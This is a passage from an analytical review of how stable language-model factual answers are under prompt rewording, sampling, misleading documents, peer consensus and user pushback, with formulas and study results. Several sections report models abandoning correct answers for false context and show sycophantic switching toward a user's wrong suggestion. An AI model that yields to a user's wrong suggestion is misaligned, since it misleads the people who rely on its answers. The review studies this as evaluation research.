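Here $G(p^i(x_k))$ is the model's answer to question *k* in form *i*. The bracket is 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they match, so one differing answer is enough to make a question ambiguous.

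Self-consistency with a varied prompt is the probability that two randomly chosen forms produce the same answer:

$$SC(x_k) = 1 - \Pr_{i,j}\left[G(p^i(x_k)) \neq G(p^j(x_k))\right]$$

If nine forms of the atom question produce "Bohr" and one produces "Rutherford", self-consistency is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. (The share of the commonest answer, which is the usual measure with a fixed prompt, would be 0.9.)

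Ambiguity rises with the number of forms tested. If each form has an independent 5% chance of producing one particular rival answer, the question counts as ambiguous 40% of the time with 10 forms, 64% with 20 and 92% with 50. The expected agreement between two forms stays at 0.905. Ambiguity figures from tests with different numbers of forms are therefore not comparable.

### Stable accuracy, changing answers

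Ganesh and colleagues tested 16 models from six families, none newer than Llama 3, on eight benchmarks in which the model chooses among fixed options. These are their results for two models on the three main benchmarks, with the standard deviation of accuracy across prompts:

| Benchmark | What varied | Llama2-13B-Chat: accuracy | Llama2-13B-Chat: ambiguity | Llama3-8B-Instruct: accuracy | Llama3-8B-Instruct: ambiguity |
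|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | Order of six examples, 50 versions | 33.0% ± 1.0 | 21.8% | 39.3% ± 0.8 | 17.1% |
| Wiki-FACTOR (statements from Wikipedia) | Paraphrase, 10 versions | 50.3% ± 1.1 | 47.1% | 48.4% ± 1.2 | 42.3% |
| Med-HALT (medical questions) | Order of options, 20 versions | 34.8% ± 0.4 | 60.5% | 34.6% ± 0.2 | 31.0% |

On Med-HALT, Llama2-13B-Chat's accuracy varied by less than half a percentage point, yet its choice changed at least once on about 60% of the questions. Llama3-8B-Instruct had almost the same accuracy, but its choice changed on about half as many questions, a difference the accuracy figures don't show.

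The 60% figure comes from Med-HALT, which shuffled the answer options without rewording the questions, so it does not show that rewording a medical question usually changes the answer. A model that prefers certain positions would change its choice for reasons unrelated to medicine. Some of the questions also refer to images that the model never receives, so it can only guess. Of the three benchmarks, only Wiki-FACTOR uses real paraphrases, and the team did not check that they kept the original meaning.

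A model can also have low ambiguity because its answers don't depend on the question. On FEVER, where the task is to label claims true or false, Bloom-7.1B had an ambiguity of only 0.6% but an accuracy of 50.0%, so it probably gave nearly every claim the same label.

### Consistent truth, consistent error and randomness

Because agreement alone says nothing about truth, Ganesh and colleagues combine it with correctness. They call a question prompt-agnostic if its self-consistency is at least 0.8, and prompt-sensitive otherwise. When only two answers compete, the leading one needs about 89% of the prompts to reach this threshold. The questions then fall into three groups:

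- Prompt-agnostic factuality: the model gives the correct answer consistently.
- Prompt-agnostic error: the model gives a wrong answer consistently. Llama3-8B-Instruct kept naming Rosa Parks as the first person in the US civil rights movement to refuse to give up a bus seat to a white passenger. Claudette Colvin had done so nine months earlier.
- Randomness: the answer depends on the prompt. Asked for the minimum number of lobes needed to form a permanent tooth, the same model chose 1, 2, 3 or 4 depending on the order of the options.

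An answer in the last group counts as randomness even if it is correct under the benchmark's standard prompt, because another prompt could easily have produced a wrong one. On TruthfulQA and Med-HALT, typical accuracy was 25% to 30%, but only 15% to 20% of answers were consistently correct.

The split also distinguishes benchmarks with similar accuracy scores. Most errors on TruthfulQA were consistent, as expected from a test built around popular myths, while errors on Med-HALT were far more random. A system can catch random errors by measuring uncertainty, but catching consistent errors requires an outside source or better training data.

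### Detectors find inconsistency more reliably than error

Many methods for detecting false answers rely on the model's own uncertainty. Ganesh and colleagues examined whether such scores track correctness or consistency. They computed four scores for each answer under the standard prompt:

- the perplexity of the chosen option;
- the entropy over all the options;
- the similarity between the model's internal representations of the question with and without the answer;
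- the probability of "Yes" when the model was asked whether the answer was correct.

The researchers averaged a score over each model's correct answers and again over its incorrect ones, giving one pair of averages for each of the 16 models. They then used a Wilcoxon test, which compares paired values without assuming a bell-shaped distribution, to check whether the differences were reliably in one direction. They did the same for consistent and inconsistent answers.

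Four scores and three benchmarks gave 12 consistency tests and 12 correctness tests. Eleven of the consistency tests were significant at the 5% level, compared with six of the correctness tests. On TruthfulQA, none of the four scores reliably separated right from wrong, but all four separated consistent from inconsistent.

The evidence is too weak to support the team's conclusion that these techniques detect consistency and not correctness. A p-value measures how reliably a difference appears across models, not how large it is. The team acknowledges that averaging each score over thousands of answers discards most of the information a detector would use. The 16 models are also not independent, since several are different sizes of one design.

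When the team lowered the consistency threshold from 0.8 to 0.7, several p-values for correctness also changed. This is unexplained, since whether an answer is correct does not depend on that threshold. The overall pattern held, with 12 significant consistency tests and four significant correctness tests.

Cacioli's results on short trivia answers show that one such signal, log-probability, can separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well. The two findings are compatible if log-probability mainly measures how settled an answer is, and if settled answers are usually right on ordinary trivia but often wrong on questions chosen to target popular myths.

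Scores computed from a single prompt gave some indication of whether the answer would stay the same under other prompts. Generation-side measures such as token entropy may therefore help to predict factual robustness to rewording, although no one has tested this for the FRS.

### Is prompt sensitivity an artefact of marking?

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier finding of a 45-percentage-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording comes from marking that rejects correct answers given in an unexpected form.

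One study tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, and marked the answers in two ways. The conventional method compared the log-likelihoods of the options or extracted an answer by fixed rules. The other used a language model to judge whether the response meant the same as the reference answer. For Gemma-2 on a set of school science questions, accuracy under conventional marking ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With a language model as judge, the standard deviation was half a percentage point.

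This is strong evidence that marking can create large differences in average accuracy, but weaker evidence that individual answers are stable. Human annotators marked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The share of questions with answers that were all correct or all incorrect ranged from 52% on GPQA to 88% on SimpleQA. Hua and colleagues take these figures as a sign of stability, but the model was still right under some templates and wrong under others on 12% to 48% of the questions.

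Even 88% agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because most of it must have come from questions that the model always got wrong. The model graded on SimpleQA was GPT-4.1-mini, which answered about 16% of a larger sample correctly in tests by Faghih and colleagues. At that rate, it would get about eight of the 50 questions right under a typical template. Correctness changed on six questions, so many of its correct answers may have been unstable.

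Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt PerturbAItions*, provide another test of the effect of answer format. They added one word to the end of each of 900 questions in science, mathematics and general academic subjects. The words were polite ("please"), random ("banana") or insulting to various degrees. In the main experiment, each of seven models had to answer in a single token. The team then repeated the experiment with free-form answers. These are the results for random words:

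| Model | One token: original | One token: random word | Free-form: original | Free-form: random word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 64.7% | 60.3% | 76.2% | 74.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 59.1% | 45.9% | 79.4% | 77.7% |
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | 28.7% | 25.1% | 39.1% | 38.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 33.9% | 30.4% | 38.2% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 26.0% | 19.5% | 30.8% | 30.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.4% | 15.7% | 13.3% | 11.1% |
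| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 11.1% | 10.0% | 18.0% | 17.8% |

Across all five groups of words, 24 of the 35 changes in accuracy were statistically significant with one-token answers, but only four of 35 were with free-form answers. Chance alone would produce about two of 35. Much of the apparent fragility therefore came from forcing the model to answer immediately in one token. Qwen2.5-7B is an exception, since a random word lowered its accuracy by about the same amount in either format.

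Most of Gemini's drop in accuracy in the one-token format came from school mathematics, where it fell from 82% to 53%. On the science questions, which are closer to factual recall, accuracy fell only from 36% to 34%.

For the five open-weight models, Shimgekar and colleagues also measured entropy and perplexity. More insulting words were associated with slightly lower accuracy and higher entropy on all three question sets, but perplexity fell slightly on two sets and did not change significantly on the third. Entropy and perplexity can move in opposite directions because only entropy accounts for the candidate tokens that the model did not choose. Saying that a prompt makes a model "less certain" is therefore ambiguous unless the measure is specified.

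### Instability that survives better marking

The test by Faghih and colleagues avoids most of these problems. The models answered freely, the grader judged factual answers by meaning, and the paraphrases had passed the checks described above. Average accuracy changed little, as Hua and colleagues would predict. GPT-4.1's accuracy on SimpleQA was 38.3% with the original wording and 37.4% across all wordings.

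Individual answers were much less stable. For some models, the mark for the original wording differed from the majority mark across wordings on up to 23% of questions, and up to 47% of questions received different marks for different wordings.

Some of these changes were between a wrong answer and "not attempted", which was a separate mark. GPT-3.5 had a mismatch of 21.8% on SimpleQA. It answered 9.1% of questions correctly in the original wording and 6.8% by majority, so changes to or from a correct answer can account for at most 15.9 points of the mismatch. The model must therefore have switched between giving a wrong answer and declining to answer on at least 5.9% of all questions.

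The two sides of the dispute therefore disagree less than they seem to. Better marking removes most of the variation in average accuracy, but a substantial share of individual answers still changes with the wording, which a small spread in average accuracy cannot rule out. In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) recount an earlier objection that such a spread can't distinguish a model that repeats one wrong answer from one that gives a different wrong answer to each template.

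Newer models are more stable, though not immune. Yu and colleagues trained a small model to write paraphrases that keep the meaning but provoke errors, and tried them on questions that each model had first answered correctly:

| Model | Question set | Wrong after one paraphrase | Wrong after at least one of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | SimpleQuestions | 36.8% | 73.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TruthfulQA | 45.5% | 85.8% |
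| GPT-5 | SimpleQuestions | 9.9% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5 | TruthfulQA | 6.2% | 14.6% |

These rates were measured under deliberate pressure, so ordinary rewording would probably cause fewer errors. Some of the failures may also have occurred because the judge that checked the paraphrases accepted ones that changed the question's meaning. On TruthfulQA, this judge accepted 87.5% of the paraphrases, while human annotators accepted 83% in a sample of 100 questions. If the judge wrongly accepts four or five paraphrases in 100, changes of meaning could explain much of GPT-5's 6.2% failure rate, but only a small part of Qwen's 45.5%.

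*Brittlebench* (2026) finds that typing errors alone lower Claude Opus 4.5's MMLU score by about 2%, a modest effect on a strong model. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) finds that the effect of changing a prompt depends jointly on the model, the question set and the kind of change, so a single figure for a model's prompt robustness would be misleading.

### What rewording and sampling each miss

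Sampling answers to one wording of a question cannot show that the model favours a wrong answer under another wording. Taking the greedy answer to each of many wordings can show this, but it doesn't measure the answer's probability, so it would miss that a correct answer has a probability of only 0.6, for example.

Rewording a prompt also affects parts of a system that sampling does not. Ganesh and colleagues added a search step to their models and found that paraphrases of the same Wiki-FACTOR prompt could retrieve different documents. This happened for about 70% to 75% of the prompts with inconsistent answers, compared with 24% to 29% of those with consistently correct answers. Misleading documents are a separate problem because they add information instead of rewording the prompt.

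A test with ten wordings needs ten greedy answers per question, while the full FRS procedure needs a hundred samples. The test works with any model that returns text, and testers can reuse the wordings on every model. However, they must first write and check the wordings, usually with a second model, whose mistakes carry over into the results.

A harder problem is deciding which wordings to include. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, describe a model's result on question *i* as

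$$\phi_i = \theta_i + s(x_i) + r(h) + g(c) + \dots + \epsilon_i$$

where $\theta_i$ is its underlying ability on the question, $s(x_i)$ is the effect of the wording, $r(h)$ is the effect of settings such as temperature, $g(c)$ is the effect of context, and $\epsilon_i$ is random error. Varying the prompt explores *s*, and varying the temperature explores *r*. The effects of wording average out only over the wordings that people would naturally use, and nobody knows that distribution. Ten paraphrases by GPT-4.1-mini are a sample of how GPT-4.1-mini writes. A robustness score therefore always describes a particular set of wordings.

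The softmax formula suggests that tests that reword the prompt should partly agree with tests that raise the temperature. Greedy decoding switches to a rival answer when rewording lifts the rival's logit above the correct answer's. A correct answer with a small logit lead is therefore at risk from rewording, and often from a higher temperature too. The tests should sometimes disagree because an answer's breaking temperature also depends on how many rivals it has, which matters much less for rewording.

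The FRS can therefore be higher for the answer that is more at risk from rewording. It is higher when Bohr has a probability of 0.765 and Rutherford is the only rival than when Bohr has a probability of 0.9 and there are nine rivals. But Bohr leads by only 1.2 logits in the first case, compared with 4.4 in the second, so a much smaller shift in the logits would make the model answer "Rutherford".

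## Do answers that are stable under sampling survive a change of context?

An answer that a model repeats in every sample can still change when a document or another speaker contradicts it. Unlike rewording, a contradiction adds information about the answer, so it can move the logits much further. In the toy distribution, Bohr's logit leads each rival's by 4.4. A passage that raises only Rutherford's logit by 2 leaves the greedy answer unchanged, but one that raises it by 10 changes the answer to Rutherford.

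Stability under sampling should therefore predict resistance best when the shift from the context is about as large as typical leads. A shift far larger than any lead changes every answer, and one far smaller changes none. The experiments described here fit this prediction fairly well, although none measured the shift directly.

### Thirty correct answers out of thirty

Xu and colleagues collected 995 questions that Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct answered correctly in all 30 samples, with a fixed prompt and a temperature of 0.7. They then showed the model made-up responses in which other AI agents all confidently gave the same plausible wrong answer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

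Thirty matching answers are weaker evidence of certainty than they seem. At a temperature of 0.7, the toy answer has a probability of 0.983, so it would appear in all 30 samples about 60% of the time, even though the model gets it wrong one time in ten at temperature 1. An answer with a lead of 15 would appear in all 30 almost every time. The 995 questions probably include both kinds of answer, and 30 samples are not enough to distinguish them.

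The pilot shows that perfect self-consistency gives little protection against a false consensus. It didn't include less consistent answers, so it can't show whether they would have done worse.

### Neighbor-Consistency Belief

Xu and colleagues propose that a correct answer is more robust if the model also knows related facts. Their measure, Neighbor-Consistency Belief (NCB), combines the model's record on the original question with its record on these "neighbour" questions:

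$$S_{\text{NCB}} = \hat{p}(q^*) \prod_{i=1}^{m} \hat{p}(q_i)^{1/m}$$

Here $\hat{p}(q^*)$ is the share of samples that answer the original question correctly, $\hat{p}(q_i)$ is the same share for neighbour question *i*, and *m* is the number of neighbours. The product is a geometric mean, so adding neighbours doesn't automatically lower the score.

For the atom question, the neighbours might be "Was Niels Bohr a physicist?", "Was Niels Bohr alive in 1913?" and a multiple-choice question about which physicist founded an institute in Copenhagen. Suppose the model names Bohr in every sample and answers the neighbours correctly in 10, 9 and 6 samples out of 10. Its NCB is (1.0 × 0.9 × 0.6)^(1/3) = 0.81. If it answered them correctly in 10, 5 and 1 samples, its NCB would be 0.37, although self-consistency on the original question is 1.0 in both cases. If the model never answers one of the neighbours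 correctly, the score is 0.

The main experiment used 2,000 questions with about eight neighbours each. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the neighbours, other models checked them, and at least two of three human experts had to approve each one. For each of four models, the team took the questions that the model answered with perfect self-consistency and compared the 35% with the highest NCB to the 35% with the lowest.

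There were two kinds of interference. In the peer tests, other agents gave a wrong answer or stated true facts about the wrong person or thing. In the source tests, similar material came from sources ranging from a conspiracy forum to a scientific journal. The table gives the share of correct answers lost after a single piece of interference:

| Model | Peers, low NCB | Peers, high NCB | Sources, low NCB | Sources, high NCB |
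|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25.7% | 16.0% | 20.5% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 28.8% | 17.6% | 24.3% | 14.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 22.6% | 11.3% | 22.1% | 12.3% |
| OLMo2-32B | 28.3% | 18.7% | 19.3% | 11.8% |

These losses are relative to accuracy without interference, which was at least 99.4% in every group, so expressing them in percentage points would barely change the figures. The gap is consistent across models and tests, but even the high-NCB answers failed 11% to 19% of the time.

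One case shows how a stable answer can change when the model doesn't know a related fact. A model always answered correctly that the Belfast and Moosehead Lake Railroad began in Belfast, in Waldo County, Maine, but when asked directly, it denied that Belfast was in Waldo County. It was then given a passage that treated Belfast's location in the county as only a claim and cited "verified records" that placed Burnham Junction in the county. The model changed its answer to Burnham Junction.

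NCB may predict robustness partly because high-NCB questions are about better-known facts. When a language model rated popularity on a ten-point scale, the median was about 7 for high-NCB questions and about 4 for low-NCB ones. The low-NCB questions were also harder. The study doesn't compare high- and low-NCB questions of equal popularity, so it doesn't show how much the neighbours improve the prediction beyond popularity alone.

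A training experiment gives stronger evidence that a model can answer correctly and still change its answer when the context changes. Qwen2.5-32B was trained on paraphrases of 100 facts that it had mostly got wrong. Its ordinary accuracy rose to 92.4%, but its accuracy was only 20.1% in the peer tests and 41.6% in the source tests. Further training to give the same answer with and without surrounding text left ordinary accuracy almost unchanged, at 93.0%, but raised accuracy to 58.1% in the peer tests and 63.0% in the source tests. The further training also used more data, which may explain part of the gain.

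### Why the pilot's drop was so much larger

In the pilot, Qwen3 lost about two-thirds of its correct answers, while in the main table even its low-NCB group lost less than a third. The paper's abstract blames "mild contextual interference" for the pilot's drop, but the appendix describes that interference as a unanimous false consensus. The main table uses only one piece of interference.

That difference explains only part of the gap. In another test, Xu and colleagues showed Qwen3 the same wrong answer from six peers, and its accuracy was still 62% in the low-NCB group and 81% in the high-NCB group. With ten opposing peers, accuracy was 60% and 80%, and all four figures are far above 33.8%.

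The number of peers matters in some experiments. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) reports that Llama3-70B's conformity rate in one test fell from 69.9% to 32.6% when the majority shrank from six agents to three. The appendix on the pilot doesn't give the number of peers, but the pilot's peers would have to be much more persuasive than the ten in the later test to account for the result.

Differences in the questions and the marking could also have contributed to the pilot's lower figure. Both experiments drew on the same three question sets, but for the main one the team rewrote ambiguous questions and balanced the subjects. The main experiment also excluded refusals when calculating accuracy. If the pilot counted refusals as wrong, that alone would have lowered its figure. The 33.8% is best treated as the result of one severe and incompletely described test, and the later figures are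 a better guide to how often this model's stable answers survive a change of context.

They may also overstate how much the model has lost. Asking Qwen3 to reconsider its answer in a second turn reduced the loss in its low-NCB group from 28.8% to 16.0%. Asking a model to reason before answering was less reliable, and raised the loss in Qwen2.5's low-NCB group from 25.7% to 31.6%.

### Graded belief stability

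Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, also look beyond individual facts, but use the model's internal activity instead of its answers. Their example is a model that gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but also treats "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible. The two true claims look equally secure when considered separately, but only the Oslo claim conflicts with another claim the model treats as plausible.

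They define the stability of a belief *P* as the share of other statements that leave it standing:

$$\gamma(P) = \frac{|\{x \in X \setminus \{P\} : \Pr(P \mid x) > t\}|}{|X \setminus \{P\}|}$$

*X* is the set of statements that the model believes or is undecided about, and *t* is the threshold for belief. If the model's degree of belief in *P* stays above *t* alongside 180 of 200 other statements, the stability of *P* is 0.90.

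The probabilities come from a probe, a small classifier that the team trained on a model's hidden states (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text). For each statement, the probe gives probabilities for true, false and neither. A statement counts as a belief if "true" is the most probable of the three, and *t* is the lowest probability of "true" among the beliefs. To estimate $\Pr(P \mid x)$, the team applies a second probe to the hidden states for a sentence of the form "Given *x*, *P*".

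The team applied this to 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, using statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the definitions of words. A belief's probability alone explained less than half of the variation in its stability, with a median R² of 0.46 for cities, 0.39 for medicines and 0.47 for words.

Measurement error must explain some of the remainder, but not all of it, because statements that were unusually fragile for one model tended to be fragile for others too, with median correlations between 0.23 and 0.31. The paper acknowledges that shared quirks of the statements or the probing method could produce some of that agreement.

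To see whether the measure predicts behaviour, Dies and colleagues paired beliefs of similar probability but different stability. They asked the model whether each statement was true, then challenged its answer three times with remarks such as "I'm not convinced." After each challenge they recorded the probability of the model's first answer. This probability changed more on average for the less stable beliefs in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject.

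The effect is small. The median difference in movement was between 0.011 and 0.026 per challenge, on a scale where 1 is a complete reversal. Only 11 of the 36 confidence intervals were entirely above zero, and one was entirely below. Movement also includes increases in support for the first answer, so it does not measure how often the model gave way to a challenge.

The "belief probability" here is the probe's estimate, which may differ from the token probabilities that determine the model's answers. The study is evidence that one number per fact misses part of how context affects the model's belief in that fact. It doesn't test whether an answer's entropy or breaking temperature would miss the same part.

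### Confidence before and after false information

Before helping to develop the Factual Robustness Score, Fastowski and Kasneci studied false information in the prompt. In *Understanding Knowledge Drift in LLMs through Misinformation* (2024), they took TriviaQA questions that each model had answered correctly and put a false statement before them, such as "Alfred Hitchcock directed 2001: A Space Odyssey." They call the resulting changes in a model's knowledge and beliefs "knowledge drift", although a prompt can change the model's answers but not its parameters.

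| Model | No added statement | Unrelated statement | False statement, once | False statement, ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.7% | 95.8% | 92.1% | 68.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 98.2% | 91.4% | 78.1% | 57.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 100.0% | 86.6% | 51.6% | 26.5% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 82.9% | 73.4% | 35.9% | 15.8% |

The instructions also mattered. When the prompt asked for a "true and exact" answer instead of an exact one, GPT-4o kept 81.0% accuracy after ten repetitions.

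After models read a single false statement, their wrong answers generally had higher entropy than their correct ones. But as the statement was repeated, the models became more certain of their wrong answers, and Fastowski and Kasneci conclude that uncertainty is a poor detector of manipulation. They measured uncertainty after the model had read the false statement, when low entropy may mean only that the model has accepted it. To find out whether confidence predicts resistance, a tester has to measure confidence before the model reads the statement.

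*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested language models on more than 1,200 questions on subjects such as drug doses, sports records and names. The researchers recorded the average token probability of each model's answer without a document, then gave the model a document in which they had altered the relevant fact. The higher the initial probability, the less often the model adopted the document's answer. For every 10-point rise in probability, the adoption rate fell by 1 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the subject and model.

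Even where the relationship was steepest, going from no confidence to complete confidence would lower adoption of the document's answer by only 45 percentage points. When the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o followed the document 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3%. Models were also less likely to adopt a value the further it was from the truth, which confidence in the original answer can't explain on its own.

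Wu and colleagues used this relation to choose between a model's answer without the document and its answer with it. They ranked each answer's probability against those of other answers given under the same condition, and kept the answer with the higher rank. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. It wrongly followed the document in 10.7% of cases, down from 30.4%, but wrongly kept its own answer in 8.5%, up from 2.1%.

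Later work supports the same conclusion with repeated answers. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Conformity in Large Language Models*, found that models conform to a majority more readily when they are uncertain of their own prediction. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, tested seven models on multiple-choice questions. They sampled each model's answer 100 times at a temperature of 1 (50 times for GPT-5.4), then had a user suggest a different, wrong option. This is how often the models switched:

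| Questions | Seven models: samples all agreed | Seven models: samples disagreed | GPT-5.4: samples all agreed | GPT-5.4: samples disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% | 16.6% | 18.1% |
| Medical treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% | 9.8% | 16.3% |
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% | 5.5% | 21.9% |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% | 13.9% | 29.9% |

Disagreement among samples predicted answer switching on every question set, but much more strongly on some than on others. Llama 3.3 70B switched answers on 7.0% of the economics questions where its samples agreed and on 77.2% of those where they disagreed, though there were only about 35 questions in the second group. Olmo 3.1 32B hardly ever switched answers on business questions, whether its samples agreed or not.

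Guo and colleagues attribute switching after perfect agreement among samples to "pure sycophancy", a tendency, acquired in training, to side with the user. This is too confident, because a model that gives an answer with probability 0.99 will still give it 100 times in a row 37% of the time. Some of these switches may reflect uncertainty that the samples didn't reveal.

### When the context overwhelms confidence

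A single contradicting sentence can change nearly every answer. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put one such sentence before each of 450 questions and ran the models at temperature 0. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the sentence's answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. Whether the question was about something famous or obscure made little difference for four of the five models tested. Some of the models' original answers were probably wrong, so these rates don't measure how often the models lost a correct answer.

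The results changed when the model had already answered the question earlier in the conversation. Claude then followed the contradicting sentence 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. Fame now affected the results for all five models. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, followed the sentence on 84.6% of the most obscure questions but only 53.8% of the most famous ones.

The comparison of leads and shifts would predict this pattern. When the context is overwhelming, little variation is left for confidence to explain, but how well the model knows the fact starts to matter as the context's influence weakens. However, fame is only a proxy for that knowledge and doesn't measure the model's confidence.

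Confidence was a weaker predictor in a 2024 study by Marjanović and colleagues, cited by Jeripity Venkata, where semantic entropy had practically no correlation (0.003) with resistance to context. The study included facts that change over time, and how changeable a fact was predicted resistance better than semantic entropy did.

Stated confidence is also a weak guide. In a follow-up, *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked eight models to rate their confidence from 1 to 5 after reading a conflicting document. On obscure facts, the ratings correlated only slightly with whether the model had known the answer beforehand (0.134) and only weakly predicted whether it followed the document. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the relation between confidence and the final decision reversed between two versions of the prompt.

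### When a model should change its answer

Most of these experiments use false context, so a model that ignored everything it read would get a perfect score, although this would be a serious fault in real use. A test also needs cases in which the document is right and the model's own answer is wrong, to distinguish a model that judges context well from one that ignores it. *ClashEval* includes such cases, and GPT-4o followed the document in 90.3% of them.

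Whether a model should yield depends on how reliable the other source is. Suppose the model's answer is right with probability *m* and the document's with probability *c*, independently, and the two disagree. The odds that the document is right and the model wrong, against the reverse, are

$$\frac{c\,(1-m)}{m\,(1-c)}$$

The odds favour the document whenever *c* is larger than *m*. If the toy model is right 90% of the time and the document is right 95% of the time, the odds are about 2 to 1 in favour of the document, so the model should accept it. If the document is right only 80% of the time, the odds are about 2 to 1 in favour of the model's own answer.

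By the same reasoning, it can be sensible for a model to yield to its peers even when they turn out to be wrong. Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 0.98, and each peer names the right answer 70% of the time and any given wrong one 10% of the time. Each peer who names the same alternative multiplies the odds in its favour by 7. After two such peers, the alternative is about as likely as the model's own answer, and after a third it is seven times as likely. Peers with similar training tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement should count for less than this. But the peer test of Xu and colleagues described the others as AI systems in a "collaborative" task and gave the model no reason to think they were all wrong.

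Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, show that no fixed rule for handling conflicts works everywhere. They score each answer as +1 if correct, −1 if wrong and 0 if the model declines, and express the average as a percentage. A fixed rule's overall score is the average of its scores on right and wrong contexts, weighted by how often each occurs. A rule that scores 70 on right contexts and −65 on wrong ones would score 56.5 overall if 90% of contexts were right, but only 2.5 if half were. Choosing well therefore requires an estimate of how often the context is right, as well as evidence about the particular answer.

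How far a document moves a model's probabilities shows that the two conflict, but not which one is wrong. On questions with a wrong context, Pham and Tran measured the distance between Llama-3.1-8B's distributions with and without the context. It averaged 0.375 when the model's own answer was right and 0.367 when it wasn't.

Writing down what it knows before answering can help a model keep a correct answer when the context is wrong. On questions that Qwen3.5-35B-A3B answered correctly without any context, it gave the right answer only 8.2% of the time when given wrong context. When Pham and Tran first had it write down what it knew about the facts in the context, the figure rose to 67.0%. Their system repeats this step six times, counts how often each note recurs, and uses this agreement as one piece of evidence about whether to trust the model.

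*When to Trust Context* (2025) proposes a simpler use of confidence. The model first judges whether the context is reasonable, and accepts it if so. If not, the model keeps its own answer when that answer has a probability of at least 0.90, and otherwise declines to answer.

*BASIL* (2025) tests whether a model updates its probabilities as much as new evidence justifies. It asks for the model's probabilities before and after the model sees the evidence, and compares the later ones with what Bayes' rule would give. By this standard, a model errs if it resists strong evidence or yields to weak evidence.

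Models often fall short of this standard in both directions. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found that models grow more confident in an answer and more reluctant to change it when they can see that they gave it. They also give much more weight to advice that contradicts them than to advice that agrees. The first tendency may explain why Claude and GPT-5.5 resisted more once their own answers were in the conversation.

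### How far one test can replace the other

Instability under sampling is useful evidence that an answer will also change when the context does. In most of the experiments, answers with lower probability or less agreement across samples changed more often. A tester who can only sample repeatedly can use the results to find the answers most likely to change.

Stability under sampling is weak evidence that an answer will survive a change of context. Depending on the context, models abandoned consistently repeated answers between about 5% and about two-thirds of the time. A score computed from the question alone can't predict this rate, because it contains no information about the context.

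Answers with very different logit leads can all have perfect self-consistency and a perfect Factual Robustness Score, so these perfect scores are especially limited evidence that an answer will survive a change of context. The lead itself might better predict resistance to misleading context, but none of the studies described here tested either the lead or the breaking temperature against such context on the same facts.

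## Can an answer be stable and false, or known and unstable?

Resampling measures only how a model spreads its probability across possible answers, so a false answer can appear in every sample. A model can also store a fact but rarely or never state it. Experiments have found both, and stable false answers are a serious problem for anyone who uses stability as a sign of truth.

### How a repeated falsehood becomes stable

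Suppose that 95% of the passages a model reads about the first quantized model of the atom wrongly credit Rutherford, 5% credit Bohr, and nothing shows which passages are reliable. The loss in base training is then lowest when the model gives Rutherford a probability of 0.95. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 raises this to 0.997, so 15 samples would all name Rutherford 96% of the time.

This answer would score very high on generation-side measures. Its token entropy is 0.086, compared with 0.237 for the toy model's correct answer, and because it has only one rival, its probability stays above one half at every temperature. It would get a perfect Factual Robustness Score, except that Fastowski and colleagues discard wrong answers before scoring. Drawing more samples would only make the estimate of its 0.95 probability more precise.

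In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) classify such errors as "garbage in, garbage out", meaning that the model reproduces errors in its training data. They add that post-training removes some of these errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

### Why models guess

Most of their paper concerns errors that would occur even if the training text contained no falsehoods. The argument starts from the fact that a model that generates statements can also sort them. Count a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and as an error otherwise. If the model sorts badly, it must also generate badly:

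$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ is the model's error rate when sorting an equal mix of valid statements and random false ones. $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and false statements, and δ measures miscalibration at the chosen threshold. Base training keeps δ small.

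Birthdays show how the bound works. A person's name doesn't predict their birthday, so for people missing from the training text the model sorts no better than chance, and $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ is one half. There are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the second term is tiny. The bound therefore implies that nearly every date the model gives for these people will be wrong.

For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues show that a calibrated base model's error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gave an earlier version of this bound, and found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors on facts that tend to appear more than once.

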